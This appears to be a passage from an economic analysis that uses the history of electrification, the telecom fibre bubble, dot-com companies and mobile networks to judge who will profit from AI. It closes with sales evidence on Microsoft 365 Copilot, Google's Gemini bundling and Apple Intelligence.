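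Other countries' experience further weakens the case for a simple rule, because having electricity did not determine how much a country gained from it. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electric power, with gains varying widely between countries and industries. David and Wright do find that productivity growth accelerated in Britain and Japan, but Britain's acceleration was far smaller. Its manufacturing productivity grew 0.6% a year before the First World War and 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

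Some historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Applications and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2016) discusses the objections of Alexander Field, who points out that the cotton gin had arguably enormous effects with only one purpose, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes and hardly mattered. Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen. They accept that the boundary is vague. By their criteria, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but nobody can name the year it first qualified.

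More importantly, they argue that only the early theories that followed Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's implied that a general-purpose technology must bring a slowdown and then a surge, and economists had designed those theories to produce that result. In later models, such a technology can sustain growth without either. So even if everyone agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, this would not tell us whether its benefits will arrive late.

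### Whether the delay was a law or an accident

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose an existing steam-powered mill costs $9 per roll of cloth to run. A new electric mill would cost $7 per roll to run, plus $3 for the building and equipment, for a total of $10. The owner of the steam mill should keep it, because $9 is less than $10. Someone with no mill should build an electric one, because a new steam mill would cost $12 per roll, including the building and equipment.

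Damron found much the same pattern in North Carolina, where new mills after 1915 overwhelmingly started with electricity while many old ones kept their steam engines or water wheels. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had moved into existing factories. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. The same reasoning could lead an established software company to add an AI feature and a start-up to design a new product, without either making a mistake.

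Other causes of the delay were local. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, and companies with more capital could afford the change more easily. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914–17. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and roughly matched America's use of electric power in factories by the end of the 1930s. Japan, which borrowed the technology from abroad, had moved further from steam than the United States by 1930. David calls such transitions "contingent, path-dependent", meaning they depend on particular circumstances and on what people built earlier. There is no reason to treat the forty years it took in one country as a forecast.

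Some delay can also occur because the industries that use a new technology are still small. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) summarises, found that this was partly why steam brought little growth before 1830. A technology that raises productivity by 20% in industries that make up 5% of the economy raises total productivity by only 1%, however well those industries reorganise.

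The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI but would give equal weight to other episodes, such as the productivity boom after the Second World War. A writer who considers only the slowest example is likely to conclude that AI's effects will also come slowly.

### What carries over to AI

A company that wants to reorganise around AI rarely has to wait for a building to wear out. It can pay for a model by the token, and its programmers can rewrite software far faster than a mill owner could replace a mill. AI can also do some of the rewriting, whereas an electric motor could not help plan a factory floor.

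But getting permission may be no faster than it was a century ago. A mill owner could decide on his own to move his looms, while the hospital administrator who wanted to withdraw the stress test needed the doctors, and perhaps a regulator, to agree. David and Wright list changes in how people define tasks and products among the causes of delay, and better software does not automatically bring about those changes.

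The speed of AI's progress could be a reason to wait, because a company that redesigns its work around the limits of this year's model may have to redesign it again next year. Late adopters can also copy what worked, as Britain and Japan did with electric power. So an executive who starts with a cheap feature and postpones the redesign may be acting sensibly, unless a competitor learns something from redesigning early that is hard to copy.

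Adding a technology can also bring gains without a redesign. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. Electric light was cleaner and safer than gas, and a factory could install it without moving its machines. Generative AI has already raised productivity in field tests of writing, programming and call-centre work. A call-centre worker who gets suggested replies still does much the same job, so such tests show that adding AI can raise productivity quickly. To find out what redesign adds, researchers would have to compare those workers with workers at a call centre reorganised around the same model.

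### Who gained from electric power

Damron and Devine measured output, not profits, so they can only suggest how the gains were divided. Factory owners probably did well at first. Outside textiles, wages' share of the value of output was about four percentage points lower in electrified factories than in others, though the difference was smaller and uncertain among the factories Damron could follow over time. Owners had to spend part of that money on the extra equipment. Where many mills sold similar cloth, competition may have forced owners to pass much of the rest on to customers.

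Skilled workers gained too. In the cotton mills, electrification raised pay by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3% for the best-paid women, but did not raise it for the lowest-paid workers.

Equipment makers benefited from growing demand, and by 1912 the leading electrical engineering companies were among the largest industrial firms in the world. General Electric succeeded in Columbia by offering a better mill when its rivals offered a replacement power source, which shows one way to avoid competing on price alone.

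Utilities sold the input that everything else depended on, but they could charge for only a small part of the value it created. A factory might have had annual costs of $100,000, half of them for materials. If electric motors let it produce 20% more with the same workers and machines, it would have spent another $10,000 on materials and had at least $20,000 more in goods to sell, assuming its prices already covered its costs. By Devine's figures, its whole energy bill would have been between $500 and $3,000.

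Utilities could not easily take a larger share, because states regulated their rates and large factories could generate their own power. In 1909, manufacturers' own generators supplied 64% of the motor capacity in American factories. Utilities overtook them during the next decade by becoming cheaper and by helping manufacturers with the redesign. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, much as model developers now send engineers to their customers. Just as a factory could use its own generator, a company that uses AI can turn to an open-weight model if the model is good enough for the work.

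## What internet and telecom history shows about who profits

Electric utilities ended up with local monopolies, and regulators let them charge enough to cover their costs. The companies that laid long-distance internet cables in the late 1990s had no such protection. Dozens of telecom companies went bankrupt, while Google and Amazon grew rich on the traffic that such cables carry. But some owners of infrastructure did very well out of the internet, and a great many of the businesses built on it failed. So the rule many people draw from this history, that profit moves from infrastructure to whatever people build on it, describes the cable companies well but doesn't hold in general.

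### The fibre glut

Internet traffic may briefly have doubled every three months as people discovered the web in 1995 and 1996. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* traces the belief that it kept growing at that rate to a 1996 report by the carrier WorldCom. Even the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, repeated the claim. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, reported in early 1998 that the company's internet traffic had only doubled during 1997, but few people in the industry took notice. Over four years, traffic grows 16-fold if it doubles every year and more than 65,000-fold if it doubles every three months.

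Carriers built as if the rumour were true. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that spending on long-distance networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, more than tripling. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment that sent many colours of light down one fibre also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. If capacity and demand had matched in 1997, demand would have had to double every year for another seven years after 2001 to fill the network that existed by then.

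A half-empty cable is a poor investment when competitors also have spare capacity. Laying cable is expensive, but carrying one more call costs almost nothing, so a carrier with spare capacity gains from nearly any price a customer will pay. Noam reports that the price of a circuit fell by 50–70% in every year from 1998 to 2003. At that rate, a $1,000 circuit would have cost between about $2 and $31 five years later. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* gives a 2001 example in which the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million to $1.8 million in two years.

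More than 60 telecom companies filed for bankruptcy in the two years to October 2002, according to May's *A Revolution That Has Yet to Occur* (2002). Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, failed with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom collapsed after an $11 billion accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. In his statement *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002), FCC chairman Michael Powell told a Senate committee that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and nearly 500,000 jobs.

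Customers did much better. A speaker at another hearing, the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-1148*, noted that long-distance and mobile rates were lower than ever. Total revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash. Odlyzko points out that local telephone companies were stable and mobile networks were booming. Long-distance carriers and their suppliers bore most of the losses.

The cheap fibre left behind by the crash played some part in making Netflix and Zoom possible, as the usual account says, but a good deal of the money invested bought nothing useful. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, judged that about $100 billion of the roughly $150 billion invested in the American telecom bubble went into long-distance fibre and was largely wasted. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* illustrates the usual account with Level 3, which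 bought up failed rivals' networks and sold itself to CenturyLink for $34 billion in 2017. But Level 3's early investors didn't get rich. Adjusted for a later share consolidation, CenturyLink paid less than 5% of the shares' 2000 peak price.

### Equipment makers after the boom

Companies that sold equipment to the carriers did best while the boom lasted. Lucent was worth $285 billion in December 1999, and JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion the following summer. But by September 2001, $1,000 of shares bought a year earlier in the Canadian equipment maker Nortel was worth $72. According to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, JDS Uniphase shrank from about 29,000 employees to 5,000, and the fibre maker Corning reportedly laid off 16,000 people.

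Cisco, whose routers direct data around the internet, had a less disastrous bust. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth more than $500 billion, and its shares then lost over 80% of their value. But customers still needed routers, and Cisco earned $3.6 billion in its 2003 financial year, up from $2.7 billion in 2000.

Cisco's shares did not return to their old peak until December 2025, despite a quarter-century of good profits, because investors at the peak had been paying nearly 200 times the company's annual profit. People who compare Nvidia with Cisco may mean that Nvidia's profits will vanish or only that its shares cost too much. Cisco's history supports the warning about share price much better than the warning about profits.

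### AOL and Netscape

AOL connected Americans to the internet over telephone lines and gave them its own news, chat rooms and shops. Subscribers paid every month, and other companies paid for prominent positions on its pages. In January 2000 AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, and the combined company took in $38 billion in 2001, according to *Big Media or Bust* (Rose, 2002).

AOL's position was weaker than it looked because cable and telephone companies owned the wires into people's homes and could sell faster connections themselves. People could also find far more on the open web than on AOL's pages. Most of AOL's customers had reached the internet through it, but they didn't need it once they could buy a connection from one company and find websites through another. AOL Time Warner reported a loss of almost $99 billion for 2002, mostly because it had to write down the value of businesses it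 had bought with expensive shares. Verizon bought AOL in 2015 for $4.4 billion.

Netscape lost browser share to Microsoft, even though its business looks ideal under the rule that profits move upwards. It made the leading web browser, an application that ran on other companies' computers and networks. According to the court in the American government's case against Microsoft, Netscape's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from around 5% to 36%.

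Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on developing Internet Explorer, gave it away free and included it in Windows. It also offered AOL a place on the Windows desktop, and in return AOL distributed Internet Explorer to its subscribers in preference to Netscape's browser. (AOL later bought Netscape anyway.)

Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer to protect Windows. If people could run their programs inside Netscape, they would care less about which operating system they had. Microsoft was protecting a profit it already made, so it did not need to earn anything from the browser. An AI application company faces a danger similar to Netscape's if a supplier can afford to give away a competing product to protect a larger business.

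### Google, Amazon and the survivors

Google is the best evidence for the rule. It sells advertising beside its search results and other services, which depend on networks that other companies mostly built. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024.

Hardly anyone could have picked Google in advance. Odlyzko recalls a widespread belief in 2000 that online search and advertising had no business case. Google's founders had written in 1998 that search engines paid for by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Evans said in a talk, summarised by the blogger Wilson, that the first companies into a new market rarely capture most of the long-term value. His examples were personal computers, browsers, search, social media and smartphones. An investor who correctly predicted in 1996 that applications would win might well have picked the wrong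 company and bought shares in Netscape.

Amazon is a more awkward example because it became famous for an application, its online shop, but now makes most of its operating profit from infrastructure. It survived the crash as a shop, reported its first annual profit in 2003 and then began renting out computing power. In 2024 the cloud business made $39.8 billion of the company's $68.6 billion operating profit.

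Google and Amazon also survived when many similar companies did not. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* lists the grocery service Webvan and the toy shop eToys among the great failures, and puts the fall in the value of Nasdaq shares at $4.4 trillion. It also cites research by the business scholar Brent Goldfarb and colleagues, who found that about half of dot-com firms lasted at least five years, a similar share to other young industries. That survival rate is higher than most people remember, but a firm can last five years without making a profit.

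A layer can be profitable as a whole even if nearly everyone in it loses money. Odlyzko estimates that investors put only $10–20 billion of real capital into the dot-coms, about a tenth of what went into telecom, and says that the value of Yahoo alone more than covered all the failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each spent $15 million, for a total of $15 billion, and 999 became worthless while one came to be worth $50 billion. An investor who held an equal share of all 1,000 would have more than tripled their money, but one who chose a single company at random would have had a 99.9% chance of losing everything. The advice that applications will win is therefore much more useful to a large investment fund than to a founder.

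Some firms that merely added a website did well too. The British supermarket chain Tesco had employees collect online orders from the shelves of its existing shops and load them into vans, and its online business was profitable by 2003. Webvan planned a national network of automated warehouses designed around online orders, and it shut down in July 2001. Tesco already had shops, suppliers and customers, while Webvan had to spend money on warehouses and on finding suppliers and customers before it knew how many people wanted the service.

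American newspapers also put their existing product online, but their advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020, by the Pew Research Center's estimates. Newspapers had been able to charge high prices for small ads because few competitors had a printing press and delivery vans in the same city, but websites could advertise jobs, cars and flats without either.

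Teece's concept of complementary assets explains both results. Tesco could still use its shops to supply groceries after orders moved online, while a printing press gave no advantage in selling web ads. For a software company that adds AI to its product, what matters is which of its assets customers will still need when AI does more of the work.

Most businesses that bought computers and software in the 1990s never tried to sell anything new themselves. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms compared their spending with a Federal Reserve model of how much spending falling prices justified. From 1994 to 1998, real investment grew by 25.2% a year, close to the 24.4% the model predicted. The gap widened in 1999 and 2000, and Doms identified telecom carriers and dot-coms as two groups that bought too much. So a crash among suppliers does not mean that their ordinary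 customers wasted their money.

### Mobile networks

Evans thinks AI should be compared to mobile networks, not fibre. Most of the cost of a fibre network is digging, and carriers dug far ahead of demand. Mobile operators have to keep buying equipment as their customers use more data, much as AI companies have to keep buying computing. Around 2010, a surge in use also overwhelmed mobile networks and forced operators to change their prices, whereas the surge that fibre companies were waiting for did not come in time.

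Over 20 years, mobile traffic grew by several orders of magnitude. Operators now take in about $1 trillion a year and invest about $200 billion of it. Yet Evans says their share prices have stayed flat and other companies have captured all the value.

Operators found it hard to charge for data according to its value to the customer. Sending someone the details of a job offer takes a tiny fraction of the data needed for a film they don't finish. Most people wanted a predictable monthly bill, and a rival was usually willing to offer more data for the same price. If a customer keeps paying $40 a month while their use grows from 0.2 to 20 gigabytes, the operator's revenue per gigabyte falls from $200 to $2. Evans sees the same difficulty with tokens, because the number used is a poor guide to the value of the answer.

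"All the value" is too strong, though, because many large operators have paid steady dividends. A share that costs $30 today and $30 in ten years still returns 6% a year if it pays an annual dividend of $1.80. Flat share prices show that investors did not come to expect much larger profits, even as the world moved onto phones. An AI model developer with the finances of a mobile operator would be a large and useful business, but its investors would be very disappointed if they had paid a price that assumed it would become as profitable as Google.

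### Six industries and two exceptions

Narayanan and Kapur make the broadest historical case for the rule. They looked at six industries that needed a lot of capital: railways, electricity, telecom and fibre, commercial aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They conclude that in the first four, competition, regulation or interchangeable products eventually left the builders with thin margins, and many failed. Most of the value went to companies that used the infrastructure.

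Narayanan and Kapur say that telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Hecht puts the capacity of a fibre on the busiest routes in the mid-1990s at 2.5 gigabits per second. *Growth in the "New Economy"* describes a system from the end of 2000 that was to handle 256 channels of 40 gigabits per second each, about 4,100 times as much. If carriers had put that system on every fibre in the country, and the amount of fibre had also grown fivefold, as Odlyzko reports, capacity would have grown about 20,000-fold. That is about a ninth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure, and carriers had actually installed far less.

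Light Reading's *Internet Bandwidth is Ballooning* (2000) reported that the capacity of international links also grew, from 61 to 294 gigabits per second in a single year. But even at that pace, capacity would multiply by only about 60,000 in seven years. Odlyzko's estimate of a 500-fold increase over four years is safer and easily enough to explain the crash.

Their figure of roughly $2 trillion in lost market value is more reliable, since it matches Powell's. Noam gives more than $1 trillion for the American industry and $4 trillion worldwide, so the total depends on which companies and dates one counts. These sums measure the fall in market value, not money spent on cables. Much of the lost value had existed for only a year or two, in share prices that hardly any company could have justified.

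Narayanan and Kapur also say that airlines have destroyed investors' capital for eight decades because their net margins of 2–4% are often below the cost of capital. Airlines may well have been poor investments, but this comparison can't show that, because net margin is profit as a share of sales, while the cost of capital is the return investors require on the money they put in. An airline with annual sales of $10 billion and a net margin of 3% earns $300 million. That is an annual return of 15% if shareholders have invested $2 billion, but only 3% if they have invested $10 billion.

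The railway record is mixed. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimated returns of 15% a year on American railway capital up to 1860, counting indirect benefits, before competition and overbuilding damaged the business. Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of what they spent in the British railway mania of the 1840s, which was far larger than the telecom bubble relative to the economy. Many railways went bankrupt, but some of their owners still became extremely rich. In America, public land grants helped some owners build what Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* calls "private empires that controlled markets and enriched their investors".

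Electricity brought investors low but fairly safe profits. Samuel Insull's group of utilities collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, but after the Second World War regulators guaranteed American utilities a rate of profit. Phenomenal World (2026) credits this guarantee with giving utilities the confidence to build power stations ahead of demand. Utilities could not earn profits like Google's under this system, but they were also unlikely to collapse as Global Crossing did.

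Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions. According to Narayanan and Kapur, cloud companies escaped thin margins by becoming more like software companies. A customer that rents plain computers from Amazon can move to Microsoft without much trouble, but one that also uses Amazon's own databases and other ready-made services has to rewrite its programs to leave. Cloud companies also charge customers for moving their data out and discount prices for those who commit in advance to a certain level of spending.

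TSMC escaped because nearly all its competitors at the leading edge gave up. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of the most advanced chip factories doubles every four years, which is about a 1,000-fold increase over 40 years. Evans says the number of companies able to keep up fell from dozens to a handful and then, in effect, to TSMC alone. TSMC made a $53 billion profit in 2025. He adds that this was less than half of Apple's, so even a near-monopoly on an essential input left most of the money to others.

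Each of these two exceptions matters more than any of the other four industries, because they are the most recent of the six and the closest to AI. AI models run on TSMC's chips, often in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whereas railways have little in common with language models besides high costs. AI training costs are also rising much faster than chip plant costs do under Rock's law. Garicano and Saa-Requejo use an estimate of 2.4-fold a year. If rising costs eventually drive most developers out, the survivors might look more like TSMC than like a fibre company.

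### Whether regulation kept profits down

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar gives a different reason for the thin margins. American railways became highly concentrated, with seven financial groups controlling two-thirds of the track by the early 1900s, but they charged by weight and distance, regardless of how much the customer earned. A farmer in Iowa who could reach buyers in Chicago might switch to a more valuable crop, buy machinery and keep the extra profit.

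Kshirsagar identifies three limits on what a railway could take from such a farmer. Its rates did not depend on the value of the crop, and regulators eventually required those rates to be "reasonable and just". The railway also couldn't easily see which farms were doing best. Finally, running a farm took different skills from running a railway, and regulators blocked attempts to expand into other businesses. He finds similar limits on electric utilities and telecom carriers.

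Kshirsagar thinks AI suppliers are free of all three constraints. No regulator caps the price of a token. A company that sells access to a model can see which customers are using it more, and perhaps what for. Microsoft and Google already sell applications that compete with their customers' own. If he is right, the companies that own AI's infrastructure could keep gains that railways and utilities had to leave to their users.

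His argument works better for utilities than for fibre. Competitors with empty cables forced carriers to cut the price of long-distance circuits by half or more every year, so nobody had to order the cuts. American governments had helped bring in those competitors by breaking up AT&T's monopoly and opening telephone markets, but this regulation created competition rather than capping prices. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the episode can be understood only in light of such changes in technology and regulation.

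Charging by the token also benefits AI suppliers less than Kshirsagar suggests. If a start-up's sales grow tenfold and it uses ten times as many tokens, its bill grows tenfold, just as a factory's electricity bill would. The supplier captures more of the start-up's success only if it can charge well above its own costs, and competition can prevent that as effectively as a regulator. Narayanan and Kapur accept that the historical evidence is open to dispute, so they also rely on the theory that competition pushes the price of identical products towards marginal cost. That theory holds regardless of what happened to the railways, but it applies to AI only if the models are really so alike.

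### Windows and the iPhone

Microsoft and Apple earned many of the largest profits of the past 40 years from Windows and the iPhone, platforms that sit between networks and ordinary applications.

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on many sales through its App Store. Google also paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in the iPhone's browser, according to court documents in the US government's search case against Google. So part of Google's profit from an application went to the owner of the platform underneath. Apple is one of the biggest of the companies further up the stack that Evans says captured the value of mobile data.

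Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, explain how such a position can last for decades and then weaken. When software makers and customers settle on one platform, the whole market grows quickly at first. Later, their reliance on it keeps out better alternatives. The platform's owner becomes what they call a bottleneck, with little reason to risk a new direction.

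A rival rarely displaces a dominant company by making a better version of its product. IBM's mainframes dominated computing in large organisations, and direct competitors could not dislodge them. But smaller computers served scientists, engineers and other customers whose needs the mainframes did not meet. Those machines improved with every round of sales until they could do much of the mainframe's work.

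In 2010 Bresnahan and Yin expected consumer technology to threaten Windows in a similar way. They were partly right, since smartphones became the centre of the industry and Microsoft became much less important for a time, as Wilson's summary of Evans's talk describes. But office workers still mostly use Windows, and Microsoft rebuilt its position through cloud computing. The owner of an old platform can lose control of the next one and still make a great deal of money.

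Fibre companies and Microsoft both supplied technology that applications ran on, so we cannot predict which of them a model developer will resemble from its place in the stack alone.

### Where AI differs

Evans warns that no such comparison can predict what will happen to AI, because anyone can choose the one that gives the answer they want. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the company to both Windows and an electric utility in the first half of 2026. Windows was a high-margin monopoly that needed little capital, while a utility is a low-margin monopoly that needs a lot. Evans thinks the historical cases show only that an important and expensive technology can end up with high or low margins, and with many sellers or few.

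History can still help identify what to look for. Fibre prices collapsed because several companies had far more capacity than they could sell and carrying more traffic cost almost nothing. TSMC kept its margins because nobody else could make the same chips. One can check whether these conditions hold for AI without claiming that AI is like fibre or chips in general. The table compares AI with the two telecom cases.

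| | Long-distance fibre | Mobile data | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving more use | Almost nothing on an existing cable | More network equipment once masts are full | Computing for every token |
| Building compared with demand | Far ahead by 2001 | Behind when smartphones took off | Behind in mid-2026 |
| Life of the main asset | Decades | Mostly years | One to seven years, by different estimates |
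| Suppliers' own applications | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Already sell widely |

An AI price war should be less severe than the one in fibre, because each use has a cost, and a developer loses money on every token it sells for less than the computing costs. A developer can also stop buying chips if demand slows, whereas a carrier cannot recover the cost of a trench. But this protection would be weaker in a glut. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to own and run, including $0.50 for electricity and other running costs. An owner with idle chips has already spent the other $2.50, so it gains from renting them out at any price above $0.50. If enough owners were in that position, AI computing could have a bust much like the one in fibre.

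Such a glut might not last as long. Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, because better chips soon replace them and heavy use wears them out. Evans is less sure and mentions five or seven years as possibilities. On any of these estimates, surplus chips would lose their value much faster than surplus fibre, which would help prices recover. But a crash would also leave less for the next generation of companies to buy cheaply. Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models could partly fill that gap, since a published model does not wear out and remains available if the company that trained it goes bankrupt.

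The pace of improvement makes AI harder to forecast than either kind of network. In 1995, people did not know what the internet would become, but they knew that the world had fewer than 100 million personal computers and that telephone companies could not connect every home to fibre within a year. Nobody knows of comparable limits for AI, because researchers don't fully understand why the models work so well. Evans says that a new method could cut the computing needed for inference by 90% next month, double demand, or both. Carriers in the late 1990s kept their traffic figures private, so none knew how much the whole industry was carrying. Shared figures might have warned them of the glut. An AI company can count its tokens precisely and still have little idea how many it will sell in three years or what each will cost to produce.

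The last difference may be the most important for application companies. Telecom carriers repeatedly tried to sell content and services over their networks, from closed online services in the 1990s to AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, with little success. Running cables had taught them little about making programmes or software. Model developers are much closer to their customers' business. They already sell products such as ChatGPT, and the engineers who build a model can also build a coding assistant around it. An application company that buys from a model developer is therefore more like Netscape than like a website that bought its connection from a telephone company.

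## How AI features have fared with buyers

The history of telecom is only indirect evidence of how AI features will sell. Companies have been selling them since 2022, and the direct evidence so far is mixed. It is also easy to misread, because saying that an AI feature has failed can mean any of four things: customers ignore it, they use it but refuse to pay extra, they pay less than it costs to run, or it makes money only until competitors copy it. A better design might save a feature that nobody opens, but it would do little for one that people like and can get free elsewhere.

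### Microsoft 365 Copilot

The largest test so far is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams and can draw on a company's own emails and files. Its list price is $30 per user per month, on top of the existing subscription. Large companies could buy it from November 2023, but Microsoft did not say how many seats it had sold until January 2026, when it claimed 15 million. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) compares that figure with 450 million business subscribers, and *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) calculates the share as 3.33%.

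Sales then picked up. The total reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million by July, when Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had added more than twice as many seats as in the previous quarter. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, put all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, so 30 million is a little over 6% of them. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, noted that Microsoft gave no new user numbers for Copilot that month. Microsoft instead reported that daily users had risen nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, without giving the starting number.

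Six per cent is low for something that nearly all those customers could add without changing supplier. But the figure measures what employers will buy rather than what their staff will use. Foley points out that it leaves out consumers and business subscribers who use Copilot Chat, a more limited assistant included in their subscription at no extra charge.

Many of the employers who bought Copilot were paying 20–40% below the list price, according to an April report by Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. At those discounts, all 30 million seats would bring in roughly $6.5–8.6 billion a year. That would be a very large business for almost any other software company, but it is only 2–3% of Microsoft's annual revenue of $331 billion.

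If Microsoft's figures are right, far more employers should want Copilot. NHS England is giving it to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial in which, Microsoft says, it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. Over 20 working days, that is more than 14 hours a month. An employer that valued the time at only $5 an hour would gain about $70 a month from a tool that costs at most $30. Either most employers don't believe figures like these, or they don't expect to gain financially from the time saved. The second doubt is reasonable, because 43 minutes spread across a nurse's day will not reduce the hospital's wage bill unless somebody reorganises the shifts.

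Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Copilot is profitable, because the company does not publish Copilot's costs. The cost per query has probably fallen a lot. Microsoft said it quadrupled the throughput of Copilot workloads in the first half of 2026 and raised it another 50% in the following quarter, a sixfold increase overall. If all of that came from getting more work out of the same hardware, a query that cost 6 cents to answer in January would have cost 1 cent by the end of September.

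Copilot seat numbers may become harder to interpret, because Microsoft now also sells Copilot in a suite called E7, with its premium office software, identity checks and controls for AI agents. A company might buy E7 mainly for the security software and get Copilot with it. EY deployed E7 to 400,000 employees within two months of the suite's launch. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), sales of the ordinary E3 suite were weaker than Microsoft wanted, and the company was still working out how to balance them with sales of its newer AI products. Selling AI may have taken some of the sales staff's attention away from E3.

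### Charging everyone

Google gave up selling its assistant separately after about a year. In January 2025, Google (2025) announced that its business and enterprise Workspace plans would include Gemini. It cut the price of the Business Standard plan with Gemini from $32 per user per month to $14, which was $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini. According to Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025), many large companies had balked at separate charges for AI.

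These prices allow a rough guess at how badly the add-on had sold. It cost $20 on top of a $12 plan, so if a share *s* of users had it, Google collected an average of 12 + 20*s* dollars per user. The new price of $14 for everybody brings in more money only if *s* is below 10%. This does not prove that the add-on sold badly, since Google may have accepted lower revenue to win customers from Microsoft, but Google would have had little reason to make the change if the add-on had been selling well. CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes* reports that more than 100,000 customers had used Gemini for Workspace in the previous year, so many organisations had at least tried it.

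Charging every customer a little for an AI feature can bring in more revenue than selling it only to the few who want it. An extra $2 a month on 470 million seats would bring Microsoft $940 million a month, compared with $540–720 million from 30 million discounted Copilot seats. But Microsoft would then have to run the assistant for everybody, and some customers on the cheapest plans might leave.

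In its consumer business, Microsoft charged every subscriber for Copilot by adding it to the Personal and Family plans and raising the price at the next renewal.

| Plan | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal, Australia, per year | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Microsoft 365 Family, Australia, per year | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, UK, per year | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |
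| Google Workspace Business Standard, per month | $12 | $14 | 17% |

Existing Microsoft customers could keep their old plan at the old price, under the name "Classic", but many would have struggled to find that out. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over this in October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft used two emails and a blog post to tell about 2.7 million subscribers, in effect, to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. Subscribers saw the Classic plan only after they clicked "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately, and the ACCC believes many people would have chosen it.

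Microsoft apologised soon afterwards, conceding that "we could have been clearer" about the version without AI, and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). In July 2026, Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation into how Microsoft sold the plans, not the technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

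The price rise made money. Microsoft's revenue from consumer subscriptions grew 24% in the quarter to June 2026, and growth slowed to 17% in the next quarter as the price rise began to drop out of the comparison. But a payment from a customer who didn't know they could refuse the extra A$50 doesn't show what Copilot is worth to them. The refund offer was a better test, because customers who understood the email and still kept Copilot were probably willing to pay for it. Others, though, will have kept it because they never opened the email.

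Business customers may soon raise similar questions about defaults. Microsoft is adding usage charges to its per-seat price, and Millward reports that from 1 December 2026 it will turn them on by default for eligible services under Copilot licences for small and medium-sized firms. The resellers who manage these licences can set the spending limit to zero. The number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75% in the quarter before that change, which is better evidence of demand than any growth after the charges are on by default.

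### Phones and PCs

Apple advertised the iPhone 16 in 2024 as a phone built for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that rewrite text, summarise notifications and edit photos. The most impressive feature, a version of the voice assistant Siri that could use information from a person's messages and apps, was not ready. In March 2025 Apple postponed it and withdrew an advertisement that showed it. Apple had already suspended AI summaries of news notifications after one attributed to the BBC a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.

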